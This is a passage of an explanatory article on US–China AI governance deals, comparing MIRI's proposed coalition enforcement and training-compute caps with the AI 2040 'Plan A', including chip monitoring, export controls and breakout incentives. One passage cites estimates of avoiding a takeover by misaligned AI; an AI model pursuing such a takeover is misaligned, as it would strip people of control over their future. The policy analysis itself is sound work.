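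These devices are not ready for an international agreement, and most chips now in use would lack them. A government that insisted on built-in limits would therefore have a respectable reason to put off signing for years.

### Pressure on countries that stay out

The leader can also make waiting less attractive by slowing any country that refuses to sign. In the example, the laggard should sign today unless it expects more than about 45 units next year.

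The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Its Technical Governance Team describes how a coalition could remove the reward for waiting. The coalition would deny nonmembers AI chips and the machines for making them, and ban imports of nonmembers' AI services. If a country seemed to be moving toward superintelligence, the coalition would start with sanctions, then use cyberattacks, and then seize or disable hardware. Members would get access to the coalition's computing power for approved uses.

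The threat is plausible because few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, one Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. An outsider's existing chips would also wear out or become obsolete.

Such pressure would be most useful against countries other than the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that without worldwide enforcement, a deal between those two would probably hold off the next competitor for only a couple of years. But the plan depends on China being in the coalition, so it would help less in getting China to join.

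Washington already restricts China's access to chips. Anthropic argues that enforcing those controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That might end China's reason to wait but give Washington one, as in the last row of the first table. The controls hurt China most, though American chipmakers lose sales too. For China to sign, Washington would have to promise to relax the controls afterward, and China would have to believe the promise.

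### Two full proposals

The institute's agreement and Plan A both combine several of these terms. Both would put the United States and China under common rules and end the American lead. The institute's agreement would halt both countries' progress almost at once, while Plan A would let them keep advancing for years.

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The higher limit is a fifteenth of the computing used to train Qwen3-Max and a five-hundredth of that used for Grok 4. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. The halt might last for decades, under a council whose first members would be the United States and China. Both countries could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "cedes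 the U.S. technological lead in AI".

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A rests on the view that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the timetable in Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), both countries would declare their chips in 2029 and stop all new training while inspectors fitted monitoring devices. Training would resume in 2030 under common rules. The five-year pause would begin in 2035, when AI matched the best human experts in every field.

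From 2030, companies would have to publish almost all their AI research, so Chinese companies could catch up by reading it. The United States would see what Chinese laboratories were doing and would keep most of the economic benefits of AI. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032.

| | Institute's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on new training | Far below both countries' largest runs | A ceiling that rises for both together |
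| What the leader gets for signing early | Protection from superintelligence and an equal say over the rules | More time for safety, a view of its rival's research, and continued growth |
| What the laggard gets for signing early | A rival that has stopped, and an equal say over the rules | A rival that has slowed down, and its published research |
| What happens if a country leaves | It must spend 12 months helping to dismantle its AI capacity | Its rival can destroy the chips it has added since signing |
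| Remaining reason to delay | To finish a better model first | To collect more chips first |

Plan A gives the lagging country more reason to sign early, because each extra year of talks is a year without the leader's research. The institute's proposal offers China less that it could use, though a government that feared losing the race would value an immediate halt. The institute's argument for haste applies equally to both countries, because a ban becomes harder to enforce as algorithms improve and chips spread, so a later deal would be worth less.

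Plan A requires more of the leader at the start, since the United States would have to give up its companies' secrets. A government would do that only if it greatly feared the alternative. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the plan, puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A and 25% in a race, but says he is "very much not confident" in such figures.

Plan A also addresses a weakness in Gan's freeze, where growing stocks of chips make a breakout faster each year. Each country would build its new data centers where the other could easily destroy them. Hamamoto explains that China's would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, both would lose the chips they had added. But the chips they owned before signing would be safe, so each would have a reason to stockpile before the deal. Setting the baseline at a date before the talks would remove that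 reason.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that two rivals would put their economies at each other's mercy with no agreed procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, Xi and the American president argue over a new training method with shouting and threats. The critique also questions whether China, which leads in many other industries, would think it needed such an intrusive deal. Kokotajlo replied that even a loosely organized agreement would be better than the present race, and that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China did catch up.

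The planners put the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 3% to 15%. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they also see about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. The paper criticizes them for assuming the political change that the plan needs.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones, he expects an American slowdown to slow China too. But the slowdown would also narrow the American lead, so China could expect better terms if it took a year to reply. Washington could reduce this reward for waiting by naming the baseline date in its first invitation and refusing to move it.
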